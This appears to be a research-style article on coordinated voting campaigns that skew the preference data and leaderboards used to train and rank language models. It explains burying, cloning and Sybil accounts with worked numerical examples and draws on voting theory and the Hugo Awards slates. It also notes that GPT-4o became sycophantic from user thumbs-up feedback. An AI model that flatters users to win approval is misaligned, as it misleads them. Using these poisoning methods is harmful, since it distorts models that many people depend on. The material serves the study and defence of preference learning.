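# Coordinated rater campaigns: strategic voting attacks on models trained from human preferences

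## How raters' votes shape a model, and what a coordinated campaign is

Companies train language models, the software behind chatbots, partly by asking people which of two answers is better. Public leaderboards rank models by the same kind of judgement. A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's answer is recorded, whether a paid annotator, a user who presses a feedback button, or a visitor to a leaderboard. A coordinated rater campaign, or campaign for short, is an attempt by a group of raters, or by one party with many accounts, to change a model or a ranking by coordinating votes. How much a campaign can change depends on how the votes are processed.

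### From one click to a trained model

A user types a prompt, the model writes two answers, and a rater picks one. The form may also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers still reduce this rating to a win or loss before training, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes of early work at the AI company Anthropic. They keep the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Collections of these records are called preference data.

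To get from wins to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each item a score *s* so that score differences predict how often one item beats another:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99. If 20 of A's supporters vote for B instead, the count becomes 53 to 47 and the gap shrinks to 0.12. If the original votes stay the same and 20 new raters vote for B, the count becomes 73 to 47 and the gap is 0.44. Switching has a larger effect because each switched vote takes one from A as well as adding one to B, so it moves the margin by two instead of one.

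Real preference data seldom holds a hundred votes on one pair, so developers fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It is usually a language model with an extra layer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard recipe, which adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to outscore the rejected ones. The network generalizes, so a campaign's votes on one pair also shift the scores of similar answers that nobody voted on. A vote, honest or not, also has more effect when it goes against the network's current prediction, because it is weighted by the probability the network gave to the other answer winning. If the network gives A a 73% chance of beating B, a vote for B has a weight of 0.73 and a vote for A has a weight of 0.27.

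The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of strength β keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result that training to the optimum multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by e raised to (score/β). With β at 0.1, the honest gap of 0.99 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 21,000. After the 20 raters change sides, the factor is about 3. Practical training does not quite reach the optimum, but the calculation shows how a modest shift in votes can cause a large shift in behaviour.

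Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula that gives the best model for a set of scores, so that a model's probabilities, compared with those of its starting version, imply a set of scores. When they put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, an otherwise intractable term cancels out. Each vote makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

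Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs of answers. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, the kind of data a thumbs-up button produces. The method raises or lowers an answer's implied score relative to a moving reference point, and it largely ignores examples that look far too easy or far too hard to learn. It matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes work well as training data.

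DPO and KTO can treat contradictory votes differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when a majority prefers A and a minority prefers B on the same prompt, the optimal DPO model may still be more likely to write B, provided the starting model was sufficiently more likely to write B than A. With β at 0.1 and a 60–40 split, the starting model would have to be about 58 times as likely to write B as A. At 51–49, a factor of 1.5 is enough. A campaign may therefore not need a majority if it promotes answers the starting model already tends to write. At its default settings, KTO's update raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's, but this protects against a campaign only when its raters are in the minority on that prompt.

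### Where outside votes enter

Most preference data for the best-known models comes from professional workforces. Lambert describes a small contract, worth around $500,000, as weekly deliveries of data over six weeks under detailed written instructions. A campaign would have to get its people hired or recruit existing workers to vote on this data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models still comes from humans rather than from other AI systems.

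Anyone with an account can use a chatbot's feedback buttons. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Because these reactions were so rare, the team raised their share of the million training examples to 10%, or roughly 100,000. A thousand coordinated reactions in that set would make up 1% of the Love reactions. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on this signal drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. Han and colleagues call such feedback "occasionally adversarial", yet they did little filtering and relied on a separate safety reward model to limit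 bad effects. A safety model might well miss a campaign for something innocuous, such as a brand.

Public leaderboards accept votes from anyone. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter any prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. Arena's operators invite them in its *FAQ* to do this as often as they wish, and use the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard. Arena also gives conversation data to developers who test unreleased models there and publishes part of its voting records, so a vote meant for the ranking can end up in someone's training set.

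Some datasets use votes that people cast for reasons other than training a model. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 sections of the forum Reddit. Its makers reasoned that early comments collect more votes because they are seen for longer, so they recorded a preference only where the later comment had the higher score. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, which takes one net upvote. If a later comment trails an earlier one by a single point, two more upvotes are enough to create a pair that favors it. The makers also warn that Reddit's scores are public and that a high score attracts further upvotes, so a few organized early votes could draw sincere ones. The dataset covers only posts from before 2023, so a campaign can no longer affect it, but anyone who repeats the method on new posts faces the same risk.

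### What describes a campaign

Four quantities settle most of what a campaign can do, and experiments that differ on any of them are hard to compare.

A campaign's influence depends partly on its share of the votes that bear on its target. A thousand votes are only 0.1% of a general dataset of a million, but they may be nearly all the votes about an obscure company. Where one person can vote without limit, a small group can also cast a large share of the votes.

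A campaign's success also depends on how much its members know about the rule and about everyone else's votes. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators need only understand how the developer combines their answers to become strategic. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its votes. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal but doesn't give its weight, so members of a campaign using those buttons would know little about how their votes count.

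What a campaign can do also depends on whether it chooses the prompts or only the labels. An annotator working through a fixed list can only mislabel the pairs on it. A chatbot user also chooses the prompt, but not the wording of the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker in this position in its feedback-button experiments. On a forum, members of a campaign could even write the comments they vote for.

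A campaign may aim for one specific result, such as praise for a product or a higher rank for one model, or it may aim to make the model worse in general. A narrow aim lets the campaign concentrate its votes, and the model's other behaviour can still appear normal.

### Error, disagreement, mobilization and misreporting

A table of votes does not record raters' reasons. An unexpected bloc of votes for answer B could come from careless raters, raters with different values, people who were urged to take part and say what they think, or people voting against their own judgement.

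Rater error does not reliably average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators answer without having any opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shared working conditions could tilt many annotators the same way even though each works alone. It proposes an audit to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. Even so, the possibility makes votes that lean the same way weak evidence of a campaign. Consistent answers are not evidence of honesty either, since a campaign member who follows a script should pass a repeat-question test better than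 most annotators.

Disagreement can be just as misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Groups of annotators who differ in this way will look like opposed blocs, even though each person votes sincerely and consistently.

Misreporting, or casting a false vote, differs from all of this because the rater would have voted differently if the vote had no effect on the outcome. For example, a supporter of model A might compare answers from B and C on a leaderboard and think B's is better, but vote for C because B is A's closest rival. This can help A because a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an old voting rule with known weaknesses.

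Mobilization involves no false votes, and people disagree about whether it is an attack. The argument for allowing it is that the votes are true and that turning out one's supporters is ordinary politics. Such votes also count as truthful under the formal definitions. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) count a rater as truthful whenever the votes follow that rater's real preferences, regardless of who recruited the rater.

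The case against turnout drives is that a successful one makes the raters unrepresentative, even if they all answer honestly. Developers consult raters as stand-ins for a larger population, and Kleine Buening and colleagues have to assume that their raters represent it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing whom to ask as a separate problem from combining their answers.

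Honest votes can change a model a lot. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, left every judgement as the rater had given it and changed only who judged which item, keeping each person's workload and each item's number of judges fixed. In one test on chatbot safety, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe went from about 16% to 72%. In another split of the same data it went only from 0 to 5%, so the size of the effect varies widely. The organizer who assigned the work was steering the model, not a group of raters, but the experiment shows that honest inputs don't guarantee a representative model. OpenAI's update may be an example with no organizer. The company believes that ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably helped make the model more sycophantic.

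The hardest cases combine honest votes with chosen prompts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) classes it as manipulation when voters who want model A to rise write all their prompts in a language A handles unusually well, such as Amharic, and then vote for whichever answer is better. But a leaderboard exists to collect the same prompts and votes from Amharic speakers using it normally. Nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups, except perhaps timing and volume. A rule that removes every incentive to lie would not prevent this kind of mobilization. It seems more useful to treat it as a sampling problem, which a developer can correct by choosing whom to ask and how to weight their votes, than as lying.

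### The strategic rater and the adversary

Researchers make one of two assumptions about raters who cast false votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a strategic rater, who has preferences about how the finished model should behave and misreports them only if that brings the model closer to what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no single rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Other researchers assume an adversary who corrupts some fraction of the data and may want to cause any kind of harm. They try to bound the damage without considering what the attacker gains.

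Neither kind of guarantee replaces the other. Strategyproofness does not protect against a saboteur, who is happy with a model that nobody likes. A bound on damage may still let people who care about one narrow topic distort the model slightly in their favor.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also define strategic voting narrowly. A rater can pretend to have different tastes and vote consistently with them, but can't inspect sincere votes and flip a chosen few. They chose this limit to keep strategy separate from the correction of noise. Their definition of strategyproofness also protects only against one rater at a time. Protecting against a coalition requires the stronger property of group-strategyproofness, under which no set of raters can gain by misreporting together. Protecting against one person with Sybil accounts, meaning many accounts that secretly belong to one party, in effect requires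 it too, because the training method counts each account as a separate rater.

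## Why the rules that combine pairwise votes can be gamed

A reward model or a leaderboard reduces many people's votes to one score per item. This step implicitly uses an old voting rule known from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A group of raters can exploit this rule with very few false votes.

### What a single score does with disagreement

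The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all the votes reflect one set of scores plus noise. Raters who want different things break that assumption, but the fitting procedure still returns one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer when a random rater compares them. When every rater ranks all the answers, this is equivalent to a points system in which each rater gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it.

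The proof relies on the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more actual wins must get a higher score. The order doesn't depend on which opponents each answer beat.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and scores that can take any value. A real reward model gives similar answers similar scores, so the Borda count describes its behaviour only approximately. In a small synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fitted scores followed the Borda count closely.

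Equal sampling is the condition most likely to fail, because developers usually draw answers from a model that writes some kinds of answer more often than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO then follows a weighted Borda count, which weights each opposing answer by how often it is sampled, and that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. Collecting more data does not fix this. In one of the paper's examples, two types of user split almost evenly over two answers, and raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. Reweighting the options in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about electric cars also changed which option came first. Anyone who can influence which answers raters see can therefore influence the ranking, even if every vote is honest.

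### Burying a rival

Suppose 100 raters each vote on every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Of these, 45 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 30 rank them B, A, C, and 25 rank them C, B, A. A wins 120 votes (45 against B and 75 against C), B wins 130 and C wins 50, so B comes first.

A's 45 supporters already vote for A whenever it appears, so they cannot raise its total, but they can lower B's. If 11 of them vote for C over B, B falls to 119 and A wins with 120. Those 11 are the only false votes out of 300, and none of them involves A. Voting theorists call it burying when voters rank a strong rival below options they like less.

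A Bradley-Terry fit to the honest votes puts B ahead of A by about 0.15. After the burying, A leads by about 0.01. At a penalty strength β of 0.1, fully optimized RLHF would make A about five times as likely relative to B as it would be with honest votes.

The group doesn't have to calculate precisely, because A wins with any number of buriers from 11 to 45. But against 11 buriers, just two of B's supporters can retaliate and restore B's lead by burying A under C. If all of A's supporters and all of B's supporters bury each other's favourite, C wins with 125 points against 90 for A and 85 for B, even though 75 of the 100 raters like C least.

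The number of buriers needed depends on how often each answer is sampled. If C makes up half of the sampled answers and A and B share the rest equally, six are enough. If C makes up only a tenth, even all 45 can achieve no more than a tie. A campaign therefore needs fewer people to lie if it can get weak answers compared more often.

Burying can also help a majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, scaled to 100 raters, 60 rank A over B over C, 30 rank B over C over A, and 10 rank C over B over A. The Borda totals are again 120, 130 and 50, so B wins although 60 raters rank A first. Here 11 false votes would elect A, which is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other option in a head-to-head vote. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would give those 60 raters no reason to lie. In the first example, however, B is the Condorcet winner,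 and burying makes it lose.

### What the impossibility theorems establish

No sensible rule removes the incentive to lie in every case. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved this for rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without chance. Suppose such a rule accepts any ranking and at least three options can win. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or, for at least one set of rankings, some voter gets a better outcome by misreporting.

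The theorem applies to pairwise voting because a model can write many answers to the same prompt, and every comparison feeds into the same set of scores. Raters would have no reason to lie if majority rule were choosing between only two answers. The 11 raters above lied in a two-way comparison to change the result of a three-way contest.

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so Gibbard's 1978 extension to lotteries fits them better. It shows that any rule that is strategyproof for voters who care about expected utility is a probability mixture of rules that are each either unilateral (only one voter can affect the outcome) or duple (only two options can ever win). If the rule must also elect with certainty any option that everyone ranks first, and there are three or more options, the mixture can't include duple rules, because everyone's favourite could be an option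 that a duple rule never elects. The only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite.

Both theorems are about whether anyone can ever gain by lying. A rule counts as manipulable if lying would help under even one set of rankings among billions. The theorems don't cover how often such opportunities arise, how many raters it takes to use them, or what those raters would have to know, so a rule could fail the Gibbard–Satterthwaite test and still be safe in practice.

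### How large a coalition has to be

The number of false votes a campaign needs depends on the gap between the candidates in the honest votes. Suppose a million raters rank A, B and C independently and at random, with no favourite. The typical gap between A and B will be about 1,400 Borda points, because it grows with the square root of the number of raters. Each rater who buries B takes one point off B's score, so about 1,400 raters, or 0.14% of the total, can erase a typical lead for B.

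Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general version for rules that award points by rank, including Borda. If the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of honest voters, its chance of being able to change the winner goes to zero as the electorate grows. If it grows faster than the square root but its share of the electorate still shrinks to zero, it can choose the winner among options that tie for the highest expected score, but it cannot elect any other option. Xia and Conitzer, in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, proved that small coalitions are similarly weak under a much larger class of rules, including almost all common ones.

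In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) studied coalitions whose size is a fixed multiple of the square root of the number of voters. As the multiple grows, the chance of success climbs smoothly from near zero to near one, so no size is reliably safe. Walsh's experiments in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested a rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. A coalition about as large as the square root of the number of voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

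Xia (2022) shows in *The Impact of a Coalition* that, under many common voting rules, each additional manipulator raises the chance of success by about one over the square root of the number of voters. Up to a constant factor, 100 raters among a million would have a one in ten chance of being able to change the result in their favour. Electing the option in last place is much harder, and under Borda with three options the corresponding chance is about one in a hundred.

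These small numbers apply only to close contests. If the first example had a million raters in the same proportions, B would lead A by 100,000 points and the campaign would need 100,001 buriers. Under Procaccia and Rosenschein's result, a clear favourite like B is safe from any coalition that is a vanishing share of the electorate. Mossel and colleagues exclude such favourites by assuming that every option keeps a fixed chance of winning.

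The theorems behind these thresholds also assume that honest raters vote independently, which is doubtful for people who work from the same instructions or read the same news. Suppose A and B are equally popular on average, but a shared influence typically moves the gap between them by two points per 100 raters. Among a million raters, the typical gap is then 20,000 points instead of 1,400, and the chance that B's lead is small enough for 1,400 buriers to overturn falls from about 34% to 3%. Correlation within small groups matters much less. If raters vote in independent groups of ten, with everyone in a group voting alike, the typical gap is only about three times what it would be if all raters voted independently, and it still grows with the square root of the number of raters.

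Dependence between votes can also help a campaign. If organized votes attract honest ones, as they might on Reddit, the threshold could fall below the square root.

The votes in a training set of a million are also spread over many prompts, so they don't form a single election. If only 400 of them concern a campaign's topic, and opinion on it is evenly divided, the typical gap is about 28 points. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because the theorems don't cover a neural network that applies what it learns from votes on one prompt to other prompts.

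### Other rules on the same votes

Rules can elect different winners from the same votes, even when everyone votes honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 rankings for which Borda elects C, instant-runoff voting (the single-winner form of the elimination rule that Walsh studied) elects A, and ranked pairs elects B. Ranked pairs is a Condorcet rule, meaning it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. When majorities form a cycle, it disregards the weakest of them.

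Copeland and minimax are also Condorcet rules. Copeland scores each option by how many rivals it beats by majority, with half a point for a tie. Minimax elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best.

The maximal lotteries rule picks an answer at random, with probabilities taken from a game in game theory. Two players each name an answer, and a random rater decides which one wins. A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix can beat more than half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the rule behind Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that doesn't need a single score for each answer.

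The table applies these rules to the first example. "Buriers" are supporters of A who vote for C over B. The last column adds a slightly worse copy of A that every rater ranks just below the original.

| Rule | Honest result | Effect of burying B | Honest result with a copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | 11 buriers elect A | A |
| Copeland | B | 26 buriers force a three-way tie | B |
| Minimax | B | 31 buriers elect A | B |
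| Maximal lotteries | B | 26 buriers give A a 3% chance, 45 give it 40% | B |
| Random dictatorship | A 45%, B 30%, C 25% | None | A 45%, B 30%, C 25% |

Burying is harder under minimax because B beats both rivals. The campaign first has to make B lose to C, which takes 26 buriers and creates a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. B still wins at that point, because its 49–51 loss to C is narrower than A's 45–55 loss to B. With 31 buriers, B loses to C by 44–56, and A wins because its worst loss is now the narrowest.

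Under Copeland, the same cycle leaves every option with one win, so the tie-breaking rule decides the winner. Burying cannot give A an outright win here.

Maximal lotteries make burying a gamble. If 26 of A's supporters bury B, B still has an 81% chance of winning, while C has 16% and A only 3%. This leaves A's supporters worse off on average unless they like B almost as little as C. If all 45 bury B, the chances become 40% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C.

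The 45 raters do better if they all bury B and 24 of them also vote for C over A, which raises A's chance to 77%. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so narrowing A's win over C lowers B's probability. But if 26 raters vote for C over A, C beats both A and B and wins for certain. Unlike simple burying under Borda, this strategy requires almost perfect knowledge of the other votes.

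Cloning, or adding near-copies of an option, can change the result without any false votes. Under Borda, one copy of A is enough to do this. A now wins 220 comparisons and B wins 185, because B's supporters rank both A and its copy above C, while A's supporters rank the copy between A and B. Fleisig and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness on leaderboard data and proposed a harmonic variant of Borda to reduce it.

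The Condorcet rules are safe from this copy, because B still beats everything, but some of them are vulnerable to other copies. Once 26 buriers have created a cycle, adding an exact copy of C gives A a second win under Copeland, which puts A first. Minimax can fail if someone replaces B with three variants that beat one another in a circle by two to one, because each variant then has a worse defeat than A. Near-copies of a language model would probably split votes much more evenly, so this attack on minimax seems unlikely in practice. Exact copies cannot affect the other options' chances in a maximal lottery, since they only give the players a second name for the same choice.

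Random dictatorship handles both attacks. A group with the same favourite can't raise that answer's chance above the group's share of the raters, and lying only lowers it. Kim and colleagues proved that neither Borda nor maximal lotteries can guarantee such a limit, even a much looser one that still rises with the group's share. But random dictatorship still rewards extra accounts. A campaign that controls a tenth of the accounts gets a tenth of the outcomes, which may be enough if it only wants a harmful answer to appear occasionally.

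Kim and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot compute random dictatorship from pairwise votes alone. Suppose half the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half the raters rank B over A over C and the other half rank them in reverse. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second. A developer would have to ask raters directly for their favourite answer.

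### Are Condorcet rules harder to manipulate?

Minimax needs almost three times as many false votes as Borda in the example, but not every Condorcet rule has this advantage. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares the standard ranking-based rules in a simple model where some share of the voters hold one common ranking and everyone else votes at random. In a large electorate, some coalition can almost always gain by lying if that share is below a rule's threshold, and almost never if it is above. A rule with a lower threshold is more resistant to manipulation.

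Minimax has the same threshold as ranked pairs and two other Condorcet rules, but Copeland belongs to a different family. With three options, the threshold is 25% for both Borda and Copeland, and about 14% for both minimax and plurality, which counts only first choices. In this model, electing Condorcet winners does not by itself make a rule more resistant. Durand tested the model's predictions on Netflix ratings and on election data from FairVote. Its ranking of the rules by vulnerability was accurate, with some exceptions, and the best rule depended largely on the number of options.

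Instant runoff, which isn't a Condorcet rule, is the most resistant common rule in this line of research. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, notes that in earlier work it and some of its variants consistently resisted manipulation better than other classical rules, on both random and real votes. In the common-ranking model its threshold is zero, so even a slight shared preference protects a large electorate. But instant runoff needs first-choice counts, which pairwise totals don't contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among rules that award points by rank, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be computed from pairwise totals. Copeland, minimax and maximal lotteries also need only pairwise results, so they are the realistic alternatives for existing preference data.

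Durand's measure counts a set of votes as vulnerable if any coalition could gain, however large it is. It doesn't measure how few voters an attack needs, which matters more for a campaign with limited numbers. In close contests, Xia's square-root result covers many Condorcet rules as well as Borda. Replacing Borda with minimax could raise the number of false votes a campaign needs and would stop some cloning, but it would not make close contests safe.

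### Ignorance and hard computation as defences

Most of the coalition results assume that the manipulators know every honest vote. Real campaigns know less, which offers some protection. A rater who knows nothing about the other votes risks electing C by burying B, and may do better by voting honestly.

Not knowing how others will vote hinders some strategies more than others. The 77% plan under maximal lotteries fails if two extra raters join in. Under Borda, burying B requires knowing only that B is the main rival and that C is far behind. A public leaderboard shows both facts, and Fleisig and colleagues found that a crude rule of thumb worked nearly as well there as recalculating the ranking before each vote. A campaign has less information when feedback data is private, although anyone can test a released model to see which answers it favours.

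The other proposed defence is that finding a successful set of false votes may take too much computation. When voters have different weights, the problem is NP-hard for Borda with three or more options, and for Copeland and minimax with four or more, which means no known method solves every case quickly. NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, however, and Procaccia and Rosenschein argue that typical cases are easy because, with a large electorate, the size of the coalition usually determines whether it can succeed.

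In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Walsh looked for cases where manipulation is hard to compute near the critical coalition size. He used the veto rule, under which the option with the fewest last places wins, and his program solved every case after exploring only a few possibilities. In his study of single transferable voting, the hardest cases involved coalitions smaller than the square root of the electorate, and manipulation became easier to compute as the coalition grew. Computation is therefore the smallest obstacle for the campaigns most likely to succeed. Under a Borda-like rule, a group that wants to push down one known rival has almost nothing to compute, since each member votes against that rival whenever it appears.

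## Organized voting on forums, review sites and awards

Groups coordinated their votes online long before companies trained models on such votes. Brigading is the practice of arriving as a group on a rating platform to raise or lower an item's rating. Some of the best records of organized voting come from the Hugo Awards, a long-running science fiction prize, because the administrators publish detailed counts and the voters changed the counting rule after a campaign succeeded.

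### The Hugo slates

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, choose the Hugo Awards in two stages, and anyone can buy a membership. Until 2016, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists and an option called No Award, which they could place above any work they thought unworthy.

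*A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) traces the campaign to the novelist Larry Correia, who urged his blog's readers in 2013 to register and vote. In 2014 his movement, the Sad Puppies, published a slate, a list of works for followers to nominate. Only a few became finalists, and none won. In 2015 the writer Brad Torgersen published the next Sad Puppies slate, and the editor Theodore Beale, who writes as Vox Day, published an overlapping one for a group he called the Rabid Puppies. In seven of 17 categories, every work initially offered a place on the ballot came from these two slates.

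The slate voters were a minority. In the Best Novelette category, about 300 of the 1,044 voters (29%) nominated more slate works than other works. The rest spread their nominations so widely that only 24% of them named any of the five most popular works outside the slates. Quinn and Schneier illustrate the effect with an example in round numbers. If 800 people each nominate three of 20 good works, a typical work might get between 80 and 160 nominations. If another 200 people all nominate the same five works, each of those works gets 200 nominations, and the five take every place.

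This tactic doesn't require false votes. Some voters may have thought the works on the slate were the year's best. Others may have nominated works they hadn't read because they shared the organizers' politics.

The campaign could decide who the finalists were and keep other works off the ballot, but it could not make its choices win, because the other voters opposed them at the second stage. No Award won five categories in 2015, as many as in the prize's whole previous history. The only slate nominee to win that year was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which almost certainly had enough other support to be a finalist anyway. In 2016 Beale's slate still placed 64 of its 81 recommendations on the ballot, according to the science fiction news site File 770, and No Award won two more categories.

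### Changing the count instead of the voters

Worldcon members did not ban slates or restrict who could vote. They adopted a new way of counting nominations called E Pluribus Hugo ("out of many, a Hugo"), which first applied in 2017. Members still nominate up to five works, but six now become finalists. The Hugo Awards' *Understanding the Nominations Tallying* sets out the steps:

1. Administrators count the nominations for each work.
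2. They give each voter one point, split equally among the works on that voter's ballot that are still in the running, and add up each work's points.
3. They compare the two works with the fewest points and eliminate the one with fewer nominations.
4. They repeat these steps until six works remain.

Suppose 100 people each nominate up to three works, and three works will become finalists. Thirty of them follow a slate of A, B and C, though one omits C and another omits both B and C. Of the other 70 voters, 25 nominate D, 24 nominate E and 21 nominate F. Each of these 70 also nominates two works that nobody else names. Under the old rule, A, B and C would take all three places. The table shows the points under the new rule.

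| Work | Nominations | Points at the start | After the obscure works go | After C goes | After B goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 30 |
| B | 29 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14.5 | – |
| C | 28 | 9.3 | 9.3 | – | – |
| D | 25 | 8.3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| E | 24 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| F | 21 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The obscure works are eliminated first, and each of the 70 voters' points then goes entirely to D, E or F. The slate's works still share the same 30 voters, so they now have the fewest points and are compared with each other. C loses to B, then B loses to A. F is eliminated last, which leaves A, D and E as the finalists.

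Eliminating works by points alone would have weakened slates slightly more, but it would also have rewarded bullet voting, which means nominating a single work so that it gets the voter's whole point. Quinn and Schneier therefore used points only to decide which works are at risk, and the number of nominations to decide which one to eliminate.

The rule protects voters only if they partly agree with one another. If the 70 had spread their votes evenly over ten works, each work would have had 7 points and the slate would still have won every place. Votes were similarly scattered in Best Novelette, where the slates still took four of the five places when Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 ballots under the rule. One more non-slate finalist would have required 14 extra nominations for carefully chosen works, or about 600 if the extra nominations were as scattered as the existing ones.

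Even so, the new rule makes a sweep much harder. Quinn and Schneier added an imaginary bloc, voting in near-perfect lockstep, to the 2014 ballots. To reliably take three of the five places, the bloc needed 10.5% of the voters under the old rule and 26% under the new one. To take all five, it needed 19% under the old rule and 54% under the new one. They also argue that a bloc with no outside support can gain at most one extra place by dividing its nominations strategically, and that this would require very precise knowledge of its rivals' totals.

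The 2017 Hugo administrator gives comparable figures for the 2015 Best Novella category in *The 2017 WSFS Business Meeting* (2017), a post on the personal blog From the Heart of Europe. Taking all five places would have required about 125 disciplined voters under the old rule and 621 under the new one. The leading slate works received between 310 and 416 nominations, enough for three places under the new rule.

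### What happened to slates afterwards

Sanford's *Measuring the slow Hugo Award death of the rabid puppies* describes how, in 2017, Beale asked his followers to nominate only one work in most categories, so that it would get each voter's full point. Nobody visibly tried to sweep a category that year. File 770 (2017) estimated that 80 to 90 people followed the slate. Of the slate's 22 entries, 16 received enough support to become finalists, but administrators ruled five of them ineligible. Some of the remaining 11, such as the film *Deadpool*, would probably have become finalists without the slate.

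Worldcon 75's official count, *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017), shows that the slate's success depended on the competition in each category. Its choice for Best Novel got 85 nominations from 2,078 ballots and missed the final by a wide margin. Its choice for Best Short Story got 87 from 1,275 ballots and became a finalist, because the other voters spread their nominations over more than 800 stories.

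On a simple count of nominations, that short story would have come seventh and missed the ballot. It qualified because its 87 nominations earned 87 points, while a typical finalist earned points equal to about 65% of its nominations. The rule designed to stop sweeps therefore helped a small group win a single place. From the Heart of Europe's *The impact of EPH* counts three slate entries that reached the 2017 ballot this way, and all three finished below No Award. The near-perfect match between nominations and points also exposed the group, because it showed that almost none of the story's supporters had nominated anything else.

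It is hard to say how much of the decline in slates the new rule caused. The 2017 administrator gives it part of the credit but allows for other causes. Two years of No Award results may also have discouraged the organizers, and the move to six finalists with only five nominations per voter made sweeps even harder.

The rule also affects honest voters with similar tastes, because the count treats their ballots the same way as a slate's. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo Administrators' Report* (2026) describes three British artists in the Best Fan Artist category who probably shared many supporters. Two of them had 12 nominations each when they met in an elimination round, and one was eliminated with 5.00 points to the other's 5.25. The remaining artist gained points from that artist's supporters, and later from the third artist's, and took the last place on the ballot.

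### Paid votes and review bombs

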